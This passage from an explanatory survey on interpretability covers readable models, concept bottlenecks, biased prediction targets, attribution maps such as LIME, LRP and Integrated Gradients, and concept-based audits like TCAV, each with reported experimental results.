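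An explanation can also reproduce a model's answers using features that the model itself does not use. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so Rudin thinks COMPAS may use only those two. Outsiders cannot check, because the formula is secret.

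Rudin also argues that readable models need not be less accurate, at least when the data is a table of meaningful features. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, but a program called CORELS produced three rules with similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models and then correcting the data improved performance much more.

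Rudin offers a conjecture about why this might hold generally. Limited data often leaves many models whose accuracy is close to the best, which she calls the Rashomon set, and a large and varied set probably includes a readable model. She concludes by suggesting a rule that would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists.

The argument is strong for courts and lenders, whose data comes in tables, but weaker for images and text, because a doctor could learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of a single pixel. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. The sum is the model's actual computation,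 but the network has also learned what counts as similar, so it may have matched two patches of brown where a person sees two matching heads.

Rudin also overstates the benefits of readability. She discusses a network that used the word "portable" on chest X-rays as a cue, and writes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with a readable model. But the researchers on the pneumonia project chose a readable model in the 1990s and still did not recognise the chest-pain and lung-disease patterns.

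### Networks that answer through named concepts

One way to make an image network more readable is to force its answer through properties that people can name. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the network into two parts. The first part, $g$, turns a picture $x$ into a list of concept values, such as "bone spur" or "black wings". The second part, $f$, computes the answer from that list alone, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. Each training picture needs concept labels $c$ as well as a target $y$. One version trains both parts together by minimising

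$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x_i), c_{ij}\big) \Big]$$

The first loss penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concept values, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Two other versions train $g$ on the concepts alone, then train $f$ on either the concept values that $g$ predicts or the true ones.

Whether these models were less accurate than an ordinary network depended on the task. For grading arthritis in knee X-rays with ten medical concepts, their average error (root mean square) was between 0.418 and 0.435, slightly better than the ordinary network's 0.441. For sorting birds into 200 species with 112 concepts, the three versions misclassified between 19.9% and 24.3% of the pictures, while the ordinary network misclassified 17.5%. With these models, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image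 can correct that value and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy improved substantially.

A network can report a concept without recognising it properly. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that a model can rely on spurious correlations and still score well on the concepts if the validation data is skewed. This could happen with their bird data, where the original labels were noisy, so the team gave every bird of a species the same ones. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, all of them were given that label. A network can therefore learn to report "black wings" by recognising a crow from its beak or its usual surroundings. The shortcut would be in $g$, and a reader would see only the concept's name.

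A model can also fail to use its named concepts. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for this by changing the concept values and measuring the effect on the answer. If information about the answer bypasses the concepts, correct values should help less and wrong values should do less harm. Both effects were larger when the evidence for each concept was concentrated in the parts of the network assigned to it.

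*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with a written caption, which a text classifier uses to predict the class. The experimenters took pictures from the 20 classes that the model most often got wrong and added one concept typical of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12.2 to 13.8 points, depending on the dataset. The classifier clearly uses the caption, but the experimenters chose each concept by knowing the right answer, so the added concepts partly revealed it. The test also doesn't show whether the original captions described the pictures correctly.

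Developers have begun to apply the idea to language models. Guide Labs claims in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) that its model Steerling-8B produces all its text through concepts that people can understand. In the company's own tests, suppressing certain concepts and imposing the concept pattern of a refusal reduced harmful answers to a set of prompts from 80% to 29%, without further training. These figures concern control more than understanding, because copying the internal pattern of "I cannot help with that" could produce refusals even if the concepts were mislabeled. Guide Labs says that the method depends on the quality of the concepts and that the company has only begun to test how reliable the method is.

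### A true pattern can still be a fault

The pneumonia model made no mistake about its data. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana calls the same model good for health insurers but says that it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. The insurer wants to know how many asthmatic patients will die if hospitals go on treating them as they do now. The doctor wants to know what will happen to a patient who goes home:

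$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, usual care}) \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma, sent home})$$

Suppose that 95 of every 100 asthmatic patients receive intensive care and 5% of those die, while 30% of the rest die. The overall death rate is then about 6%, and a model that fits the records will predict 6%. That number is right for the insurer but far too low for the doctor. The asthma curve doesn't show which of these uses it suits, so the reader has to know how hospitals treat asthma and what the prediction is for.

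People who understand a curve equally well can still disagree about it. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to work on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. Applicants with almost no debt got a slightly worse score than those with a little debt. Five of the seven found this plausible, because people without debts may have little experience with loans. Two of these five raised the score anyway, one of whom thought that having no debt should not lower a person's score. Another kept the trend but smoothed out its small bumps, and another wanted to consult finance experts first.

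The harm done by each kind of error also matters. In a model that predicts sepsis treatment in children, a physician raised the model's predicted risk for very low blood pressure readings, even though most of them were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm seemed better than a missed case. Wang and colleagues consider false alarms much more harmful in prostate cancer screening, so they might edit a model for that purpose in the opposite direction.

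### When the target is the fault

Even a reader who knows medicine well can miss a fault in what the model is trained to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, as a measure of how much care the patient would need.

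The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups in the study, 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of one large hospital. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. With the same number of illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including practical barriers to getting care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in illness closed. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

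Reading this algorithm curve by curve would probably not have revealed the bias, because each curve could have described a feature's effect on cost correctly. Obermeyer and colleagues found it by comparing the scores with diagnoses and laboratory results. They also needed to know that the target was cost and that equally sick people do not receive equally expensive care.

The team then trained three new models in the same way on different targets, again without race, and looked at the patients each one placed above the 97th percentile:

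| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified expensive and sick patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled between the first and the last. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. Working with the researchers, the manufacturer kept the inputs and training process but changed the target to a combination of predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

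## Explanations that mark parts of the input

Most image and text classifiers are too large to read, so researchers explain the models' outputs one input at a time. An attribution map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to the output. For a photograph, the scores form an image that can be laid over the original. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain that a single ranking of features for the whole dataset would not be enough, because the features that matter in a non-linear model differ from input to input. A network may recognise one ship by its wheelhouse and another by its sails, and averaging the maps for all ships would mark little more than the centre of the picture.

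### Contribution and sensitivity

A score can measure how much a part of the input adds to the output, or how strongly the output reacts when that part changes. A linear model shows the difference. Suppose a classifier computes its score for "horse" from two numbers, the strength of a source tag in the corner and how closely the main shape resembles a horse:

$$\text{output} = 3 \times \text{tag} + 1 \times \text{shape}$$

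An image with tag 1 and shape 0.8 gets an output of 3.8. The tag contributes 3 of the 3.8, or 79%, so a map of contributions would mark the corner with the tag. Without the tag, the same image gets 0.8, all of it from the shape. The map would then mark only the horse and show no sign of a problem, although the model has not changed.

The simplest attribution method, the plain gradient, would still expose this fault. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. This method uses the gradient of the output $S$ with respect to the input $x$, which shows how much the output would change if each part of the input changed slightly:

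$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

| Image | Gradient: tag | Gradient: shape | Contribution: tag | Contribution: shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the tag | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Without the tag | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

This guarantee does not hold for a real network, because its gradient varies with the input. One of its units might compute $\max(0,\ 3 \times \text{tag} - 1)$. When there is no tag, this unit outputs 0, and a slight increase in the tag leaves it at 0, so the gradient is also 0. When the tag is at full strength, the unit outputs 2. A network can therefore rely heavily on a tag without either kind of map showing it for inputs that lack the tag.

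Google PAIR's *Searching for Unintended Biases With Saliency* (2022), an interactive article, uses networks that tell cats from dogs to demonstrate the problem. In one training set, all the cat pictures had a watermark. The team took the strongest 0.5% of the gradient values in each saliency map and counted how many fell in the watermark's area. For pictures with a watermark, most did. For cats without one, which the network often mistook for dogs, the maps were less clear, and a few missed the area altogether. When only half of the training cats had a watermark, very few maps of misclassified, unmarked cats highlighted the area. The team notes that the network may have misclassified some of these cats for other reasons.

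### Integrated Gradients

Multiplying the gradient by the input, pixel by pixel, turns sensitivity into an estimate of contribution:

$$E(x) = x \odot \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

The estimate is exact for the linear model above, but it can be badly wrong when a network's output has levelled off. If the output is $\min(1,\ 3 \times \text{tag})$, it reaches its maximum when the tag is at a third of full strength. At full strength, the tag produces the entire output of 1, but changing it slightly has no effect, so the gradient and the estimate are both 0.

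Integrated Gradients avoids this by starting from a baseline $\bar x$, an input that represents the absence of any features, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the real input in small steps and averages the gradients along the way. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give the formula:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - \bar x) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\big)}{\partial x}\, d\alpha$$

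In the example, the gradient is 3 for the first third of the path and 0 for the rest. The average is 1, so the tag correctly gets a score of 1. The scores of all the parts add up to the difference between the outputs for $x$ and $\bar x$, a property called completeness. However, the scores depend on the choice of baseline. With a black baseline, $x - \bar x$ is zero at every black pixel, so a black tag would get no score even if the network relied on nothing else.

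### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Lapuschkin and colleagues made their horse maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the output without calculating a gradient. The method treats the output as the relevance of the final unit. Each unit $j$ then passes its relevance $R_j$ back to the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$, which typically depend on the activation and the weight:

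$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

In the linear example, the output unit has a relevance of 3.8 and passes 3 to the tag and 0.8 to the shape. If two patches of pixels contributed to the tag value in a ratio of two to one, they would receive relevance scores of 2 and 1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

LRP has several rules for calculating the contributions. One counts only the positive ones, and another spreads relevance evenly over an area of the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one version of LRP gives the same map as gradient times input in networks that have no added constants and whose units replace negative sums with zero.

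Lapuschkin and colleagues compared LRP with gradients on a network that played Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In the LRP maps, relevance was concentrated on the ball and the paddle at first. Later in training, it shifted towards the side of the wall, where the network had learned to dig a tunnel and send the ball behind the bricks. The gradient maps peaked next to the ball and never marked the tunnel. The team explains that a gradient shows where the ball would have to be to change the network's prediction the most, rather than what the prediction was based on.

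### Covering parts of the input

Gradients and LRP require white-box access, meaning access to the network's internal computation. With black-box access, an auditor can cover part of a picture, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Google PAIR found that covering the corner with a box showed that the watermark network relied on the watermark. A finer grid of boxes did not show this, because each small box hid only a piece of the watermark and the network could still use the rest.

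Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, hide many parts at once. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It makes many copies of the picture with random patches greyed out and runs the model $f$ on each copy $z$. It then fits a small linear model $g$ that predicts these outputs from a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, which records the patches still visible in each copy. The fit minimises

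$$\sum_{z,\,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2, \qquad g(z') = w \cdot z'$$

The factor $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies that resemble the original picture $x$. Only a few entries of $w$ can be nonzero, and these form the explanation. For text, LIME removes words instead of patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words per review, so they knew which words LIME should find. On average, it found more than 90% of them. They also describe cases where LIME must fail, such as a model that labels sepia pictures "retro", because no combination of patches can explain that label. *LIMEtree* (2020) adds that LIME alters its copies of a picture at random, so two runs on the same picture can give different explanations.

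LIME also exposed a fault in a widely used text collection, 20 Newsgroups. A classifier that sorted messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages. The explanation for one message marked the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", none of which has anything to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such words and trained a second classifier, then tested both on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects:

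| Classifier | Held-out messages | Web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Many misleading words removed | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A builder who went by the usual test score would have picked the worse classifier. Machine learning non-experts recruited online were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations for both. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unknowingly published classifiers for this task that would not work on other text. This supports the claim that explanations can reveal unsuspected faults, although comparing two models side by side is easier than noticing a fault in one.

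### Huskies, wolves and snow

Ribeiro and colleagues also ran the well-known experiment with wolves and snow. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using just 20 pictures, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

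The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten pictures with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right, but it classified a wolf without snow as a husky and a husky on snow as a wolf. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then answered the same questions with LIME explanations next to the pictures. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

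| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the experiment had no control group that answered twice without seeing explanations. Some students might have thought of snow just from looking at the same ten pictures again, especially since both errors suggested it. Twelve had already named it from the pictures alone, though all of them had other guesses too. The experiment therefore shows that explanations can turn a vague suspicion into a firm one, but it is weaker evidence that they reveal a fault to people who suspected nothing.

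The way LIME hides a patch can also affect the result. *LIMEtree* re-examines the husky picture and notes that filling a patch of snow with its average colour leaves it off-white, so it still looks like snow. The classifier's output might then hardly change, so LIME would give the snow too low a score.

### Sorting many maps

Nobody had deliberately made the horse classifier rely on a source tag. It learned to do so from PASCAL VOC, a popular benchmark whose tags nobody had noticed. The fault was not clear from the test score either. On horses, the faulty classifier achieved an average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks the right pictures first) of 80.5%, compared with 81.6% for the neural network, although the network scored 12 points higher across all 20 classes. LRP maps also showed that the faulty classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture.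 When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave it a picture of a shipwreck on land, it classified the picture as "aeroplane".

Someone had to look at these maps one by one, which is impractical for a large collection. The team therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps automatically. It computes an LRP map for every picture of a class and shrinks the maps to the same small size. Spectral clustering then groups similar maps. It records the similarities between maps in a table of numbers and calculates from it a series of values called eigenvalues. A large jump between two successive eigenvalues indicates that the maps fall into well-separated groups. A person then decides whether each group reflects a sensible strategy.

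SpRAy found four groups among the faulty classifier's horse pictures. The maps marked the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. They marked the source tag in the remaining two, one made up of upright pictures and the other of wide ones.

SpRAy also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed free of such faults. The network only accepted square pictures, so the team had extended the others by repeating the pixels at their borders. In aeroplane pictures, this mostly produced plain blue strips of sky, which the network had learned to use as a cue. Extending the pictures differently strongly affected its output. The team had already inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut, which is good evidence that explanations can reveal a fault nobody suspected. However, if a shortcut affects only a few pictures, their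 maps may not form a separate group.

### Shortcut maps in five datasets

SpRAy groups maps by appearance, and a person must then recognise any shortcut. In *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) automate more of the work, but only for a cue the auditor can already name. They built skewed training sets from five image collections. The cue was gender in CelebA, the background in Waterbirds, the patient's recorded sex in chest X-rays, the medical centre in pictures of lymph-node tissue, and the original source in pictures of skin lesions.

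For each dataset, the team trained three models: the one to audit, a reference model that learned the same task from roughly balanced data, and a cue model that learned to predict the cue. The method divides each model's attribution map into a grid and ranks the cells by their scores. This gives three lists of ranks for every picture, $u$ for the audited model, $w$ for the reference model and $v$ for the cue model. It then subtracts from $u$ and $v$ whatever a linear regression can predict from $w$, and correlates the remainders:

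$$\rho_{\text{shortcut}} = \text{corr}\big(r_{u|w},\ r_{v|w}\big)$$

A high value means that the audited model and the cue model emphasise the same places, even after accounting for those that the reference model emphasises. Each cell's contribution to the correlation becomes one point in a shortcut map. Swapping the cue and reference models gives a task map. An algorithm then summarises the maps of all the pictures as eight recurring patterns.

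In the chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs, the shortcut maps concentrated on the breast shadow and lower areas outside the lungs, while the task maps highlighted the lungs, so an auditor can see where to look. Achara and colleagues also used the patterns to find errors. They estimated each pattern's error rate on half of the test pictures and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20% contained between 31.5% and 73.8% of the errors, depending on the dataset and the type of network.

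There is less evidence that the maps locate the shortcut correctly. Masking the regions marked in the task maps lowered accuracy by up to 26.5 percentage points. Masking the regions marked in the shortcut maps should have narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, but widened it in 15 of 20 tests. Achara and colleagues note that masking also makes pictures unlike those the model was trained on, which could hide a benefit. The ranking by risk is also inconclusive, because repeating it with the cells that lowered the correlation found more errors than the original version in 7 of 10 cases. The team cautions against treating the maps as proof of what causes a model's answers.

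The method needs pictures labelled with the cue, and an auditor who has those can measure accuracy in each group directly. On the balanced test sets, that measurement alone showed gaps of 24 to 42 percentage points. The maps can add a location and a selection of pictures to inspect, but the auditor must already suspect the cue.

### Cues without a location

A saliency map marks only locations, so it may not reveal a cue that is spread over the whole picture or coincides with the object. Google PAIR trained a network that relied on an animal's colour, and the maps highlighted the animal's face and body, as they might for a network that had learned the right features. The team warns that such a map can do more harm than good, and cites experiments in which maps failed to help people detect certain spurious correlations they did not know about.

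Some faults have no specific location in an image. One example from Pahde and colleagues is a slight shift in colour or brightness, which different medical scanners can cause. The tissue images used by Achara and colleagues probably contain such cues, since medical centres use different stains and scanners. The shortcut and task maps for these images were both mostly diffuse.

A map that reveals a cue may not show how much the model relies on it. In *Detecting bias in image classification using model explanations*, Tong (2020) trained networks on data with different, known degrees of bias and tested two explanation methods. One was Grad-CAM, which makes a coarse map from gradients at the network's last convolutional layer. The explanations helped detect the bias in most scenarios, but they were noisy and estimated its degree poorly.

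### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a map may look convincing because it traces the outlines in a picture, regardless of what the network has learned. They proposed two tests. The first replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the original ones. The second shuffles the training labels and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network can only guess on new pictures, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

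The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. In the first test, the maps from the two failing methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without using a model or training data.

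The results were mixed for gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. Randomizing the weights scrambled the signs of the scores, so the rank correlation with the original map soon fell to zero. But the outline of a bird remained visible, and the correlation stayed high when the team ignored the signs. The outline remained because both methods multiply gradients by the input or its difference from a baseline. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the product is zero everywhere outside the digit, even for a network that has learned nothing. A person could easily mistake the resulting map for a sensible explanation.

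*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) partly defends these methods. In its experiments, randomising the weights changed the maps from all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified, and the rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell close to zero after randomising the last layer alone. The paper also suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, part of the change in a map is noise, so a large change isn't necessarily a good sign.

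A method that fails the tests is useless for finding out what a network has learned from its data, but passing shows only that the maps depend on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) infers from a low similarity after randomisation that the regions marked in its maps are what the model really sees. This does not follow, as the linear example shows. Its contribution maps change when the weights change, so they would pass, but for an image without the tag they do not reveal the weight of 3. The finding about the horse classifier does not depend on these tests, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the fault by cutting out the tag and pasting it onto a car.

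### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods that are both complete and linear can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves, including at identifying spurious features. The result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. Integrated Gradients is both complete and linear, and so is SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

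Three models with a single input give a sense of the difficulty. The first outputs the strength of the tag. The second is the earlier $\min(1,\ 3 \times \text{tag})$. The output of the third rises steadily to 2 at half strength, then falls steadily to 1 at full strength. All three output 0 without a tag and 1 with a full tag, so completeness forces the tag's score to be 1 in every case. But fading the tag slightly has a different effect on each:

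| Model | Attribution score | Output at full strength | Output at 90% strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Second | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |

The score cannot tell an auditor whether making the tag fainter would lower the output, raise it or leave it alone.

The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not that they usually do on the networks people train. They do not apply to the plain gradient, which is not complete. For a linear model, the problem disappears whenever the tag is present, because the tag's score then determines its weight.

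Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely. Once that is done, simply running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can work better than many complex attribution methods. In the table above, a single extra run at 90% strength distinguishes the three models. For the horse classifier, the test was to run the model again without the tag. But an auditor has to think of the tag before removing it, and in the PASCAL VOC photographs an attribution map led the researchers to it.

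## Explanations in terms of concepts inside the network

An attribution map only marks places in a single input. Other explanations describe the network's internal activations using properties that people can name, such as "striped", "water" or "female". They can cover cues that have no location and describe a whole class rather than one picture at a time.

The activations of one layer are a list of numbers, which form a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A concept direction is a direction in this space, and inputs with more of some property that a person can name lie further along it. In a layer with only two units, the direction might be $v = (0.8,\ 0.6)$. A picture with activations $a = (3,\ 1)$ then has a score of $a \cdot v = 0.8 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 3$ for the property. The direction involves both units because networks often spread one property over many units and use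 one unit for several properties.

### Directions from a person's examples

The simplest way to get a concept direction is to collect examples of the concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, call their version testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). To find out whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras, an auditor first collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, and records the activations of one layer for both sets. The auditor then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept direction $v_C$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples. The pictures need not come from the training data, and the method does not change the network. For one class, 30 pictures per concept were enough.

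So far this shows only that the activations differ between striped pictures and others. The output may not depend on the difference. TCAV therefore measures how the output for a class $k$, written $h_k$, changes when the activations $f(x)$ of a picture move slightly along the direction:

$$S_{C,k}(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f(x)\big) \cdot v_C$$

If the gradient in the two-unit layer is $(2,\ -1)$, the result is $0.8 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1$, so slightly more "stripes" would raise the output for "zebra". For another picture the gradient might be $(0.5,\ -1)$, which gives $-0.2$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures $X_k$ for which the output rises along the direction:

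$$\text{TCAV}_{C,k} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_{C,k}(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces some direction. To guard against meaningless directions, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5, since a meaningless direction is about as likely to lower the output as to raise it. They used this test to reject a high score for "dotted" in one layer for zebras.

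The score counts only the sign of a concept's effect, so a concept that slightly raises the output for every zebra gets a score of 1, and so does a concept that decides every answer. In a layer whose activations feed straight into a weighted sum, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the score can only be 0 or 1. This may be one reason TCAV, the other method Tong tested, also estimated the degree of bias poorly.

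Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. As expected, red was relevant to the class "fire engine" and stripes to "zebra". But "female" was also highly relevant to "apron", and a concept defined by pictures of people of one race was highly relevant to "ping-pong ball", although neither network had received labels for gender or race. The researchers present these results as confirming their suspicions, and earlier work had already noticed the ping-pong link. TCAV can only test concepts that an auditor proposes, so an auditor who never thinks of connecting aprons with gender will not discover that link.

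The direction also depends on the pictures used to define it, so it can contain a spurious correlation of its own. appliedAI TransferLab's *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, a short review of the method, warns that a direction meant to represent "male" may represent "person in a suit" if the auditor chooses the counterexamples carelessly. Kim and colleagues saw something similar when they sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" direction and the top three were all pinstripes.

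### Captions and eye disease

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written across each picture. In one training set, every caption named the right object, while in the others, random words replaced some or all of the captions. The team then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where any network that relied on them would do badly. All four networks had mainly used the image to recognise cabs, but for cucumbers, some had used the caption and others the image. The TCAV scores for the image and caption concepts closely matched these results.

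Fifty people recruited online then looked at saliency maps for two of the networks and rated how important the image and the caption were. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. This is serious evidence against the maps, but the comparison between the two methods is uneven because the participants had to interpret pictures, while TCAV received the two candidate concepts in advance and returned a number for each.

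Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 1, the concept score was high for a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with grade 2, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor working with the team said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The concept scores helped explain an error that the team could already see in the test results.

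### Candidates from a network's mistakes

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for spurious concepts without starting from a list of candidates. Their method needs a trained network and an audit set of correctly labelled pictures kept back from training. Nobody has to label the backgrounds of the pictures or the gender of the people in them.

For each class, the method takes the audit pictures that the network assigns to that class, cuts patches out of them, and records each patch's activations in the last layer before the classifier. The result is a table $A$ with one row per patch. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

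$$A \approx U W^{\top}, \qquad U \ge 0,\quad W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a candidate concept direction, and each row of $U$ gives the strength of each candidate in one patch. Since no entry is negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out, and the resulting directions are often recognisable. With ten directions per class, the waterbird class had one for bird features and another for the sea.

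The method then uses the network's mistakes to work out which candidates are spurious. Suppose the network classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird. The bird is in the picture, so the evidence missing for "waterbird" is probably the water. If the network classifies a landbird over water as a waterbird, the water is probably to blame. To test this, the method leaves the weights alone and moves the activations $a$ one step in the direction that lowers the loss $L$ for the correct label:

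$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

Here $d$ is the size of the step. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is present in the activations and 0 if it is not. The bias score of concept $k$ for a class is

$$S_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|\text{FN}|}\sum_{\text{FN}} \big[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\big] + \frac{1}{|\text{FP}|}\sum_{\text{FP}} \big[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\big]\right)$$

FN is the set of false negatives, pictures of the class that the network missed, and FP is the set of false positives, pictures it wrongly assigned to the class. If the step adds "sea" to 70 of 100 false negatives for the waterbird class and removes it from 60 of 100 false positives, the score for "sea" is 0.65. The team treats any concept that scores above 0.55 as spurious.

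This threshold worked well on Waterbirds. In the patches where the selected concepts were strongest, on average more than 80% of the pixels belonged to the background. An automatic program labelled the patches with words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds.

### Suppressing the suspected concepts

Vitry and colleagues then subtracted the selected concepts from the activations of each test picture, scaled the result back to its original length, and passed it to the classifier. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen concepts.

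| Dataset and measure | Original network | Selected concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all pictures | 82.1% | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA, all pictures | 95.3% | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| CelebA, worst group | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

Removing concepts raised worst-group accuracy by 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA, without retraining. The Waterbirds gain clearly depends on removing the right concepts. The evidence is weaker for CelebA, because worst-group accuracy after removing random concepts had a margin of ±17.9 points, which is larger than the gain.

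Although gender is the known cue for blond hair in CelebA, the concepts the method selected were only weakly correlated with it. Vitry and colleagues measured the correlation between each concept's presence and the gender labels on a scale from 0 to 1, ignoring the sign. The selected concepts averaged 0.163, hardly more than the 0.124 for the others, and none exceeded 0.4. On Waterbirds, the corresponding figures for the background were 0.389 and 0.154. The CelebA patches showed long hair, lips, foreheads and eye make-up. The team suggests that gender is spread over the whole face, so small patches capture only fragments of it. Removing these fragments reduced the unfairness, but an auditor looking at patches of long hair might well conclude that the network was correctly recognising hair.

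The method did not help with handwritten digits whose colour matched the digit 95% of the time. Removing the selected concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the audit set, possibly because the network had encoded colour and shape together. The method never found the link between the digit nine and the colour grey in ten runs with each kind of audit set. Networks trained on digits with no link to colour still had one or two concepts above the threshold on average, and removing these false alarms did harm.

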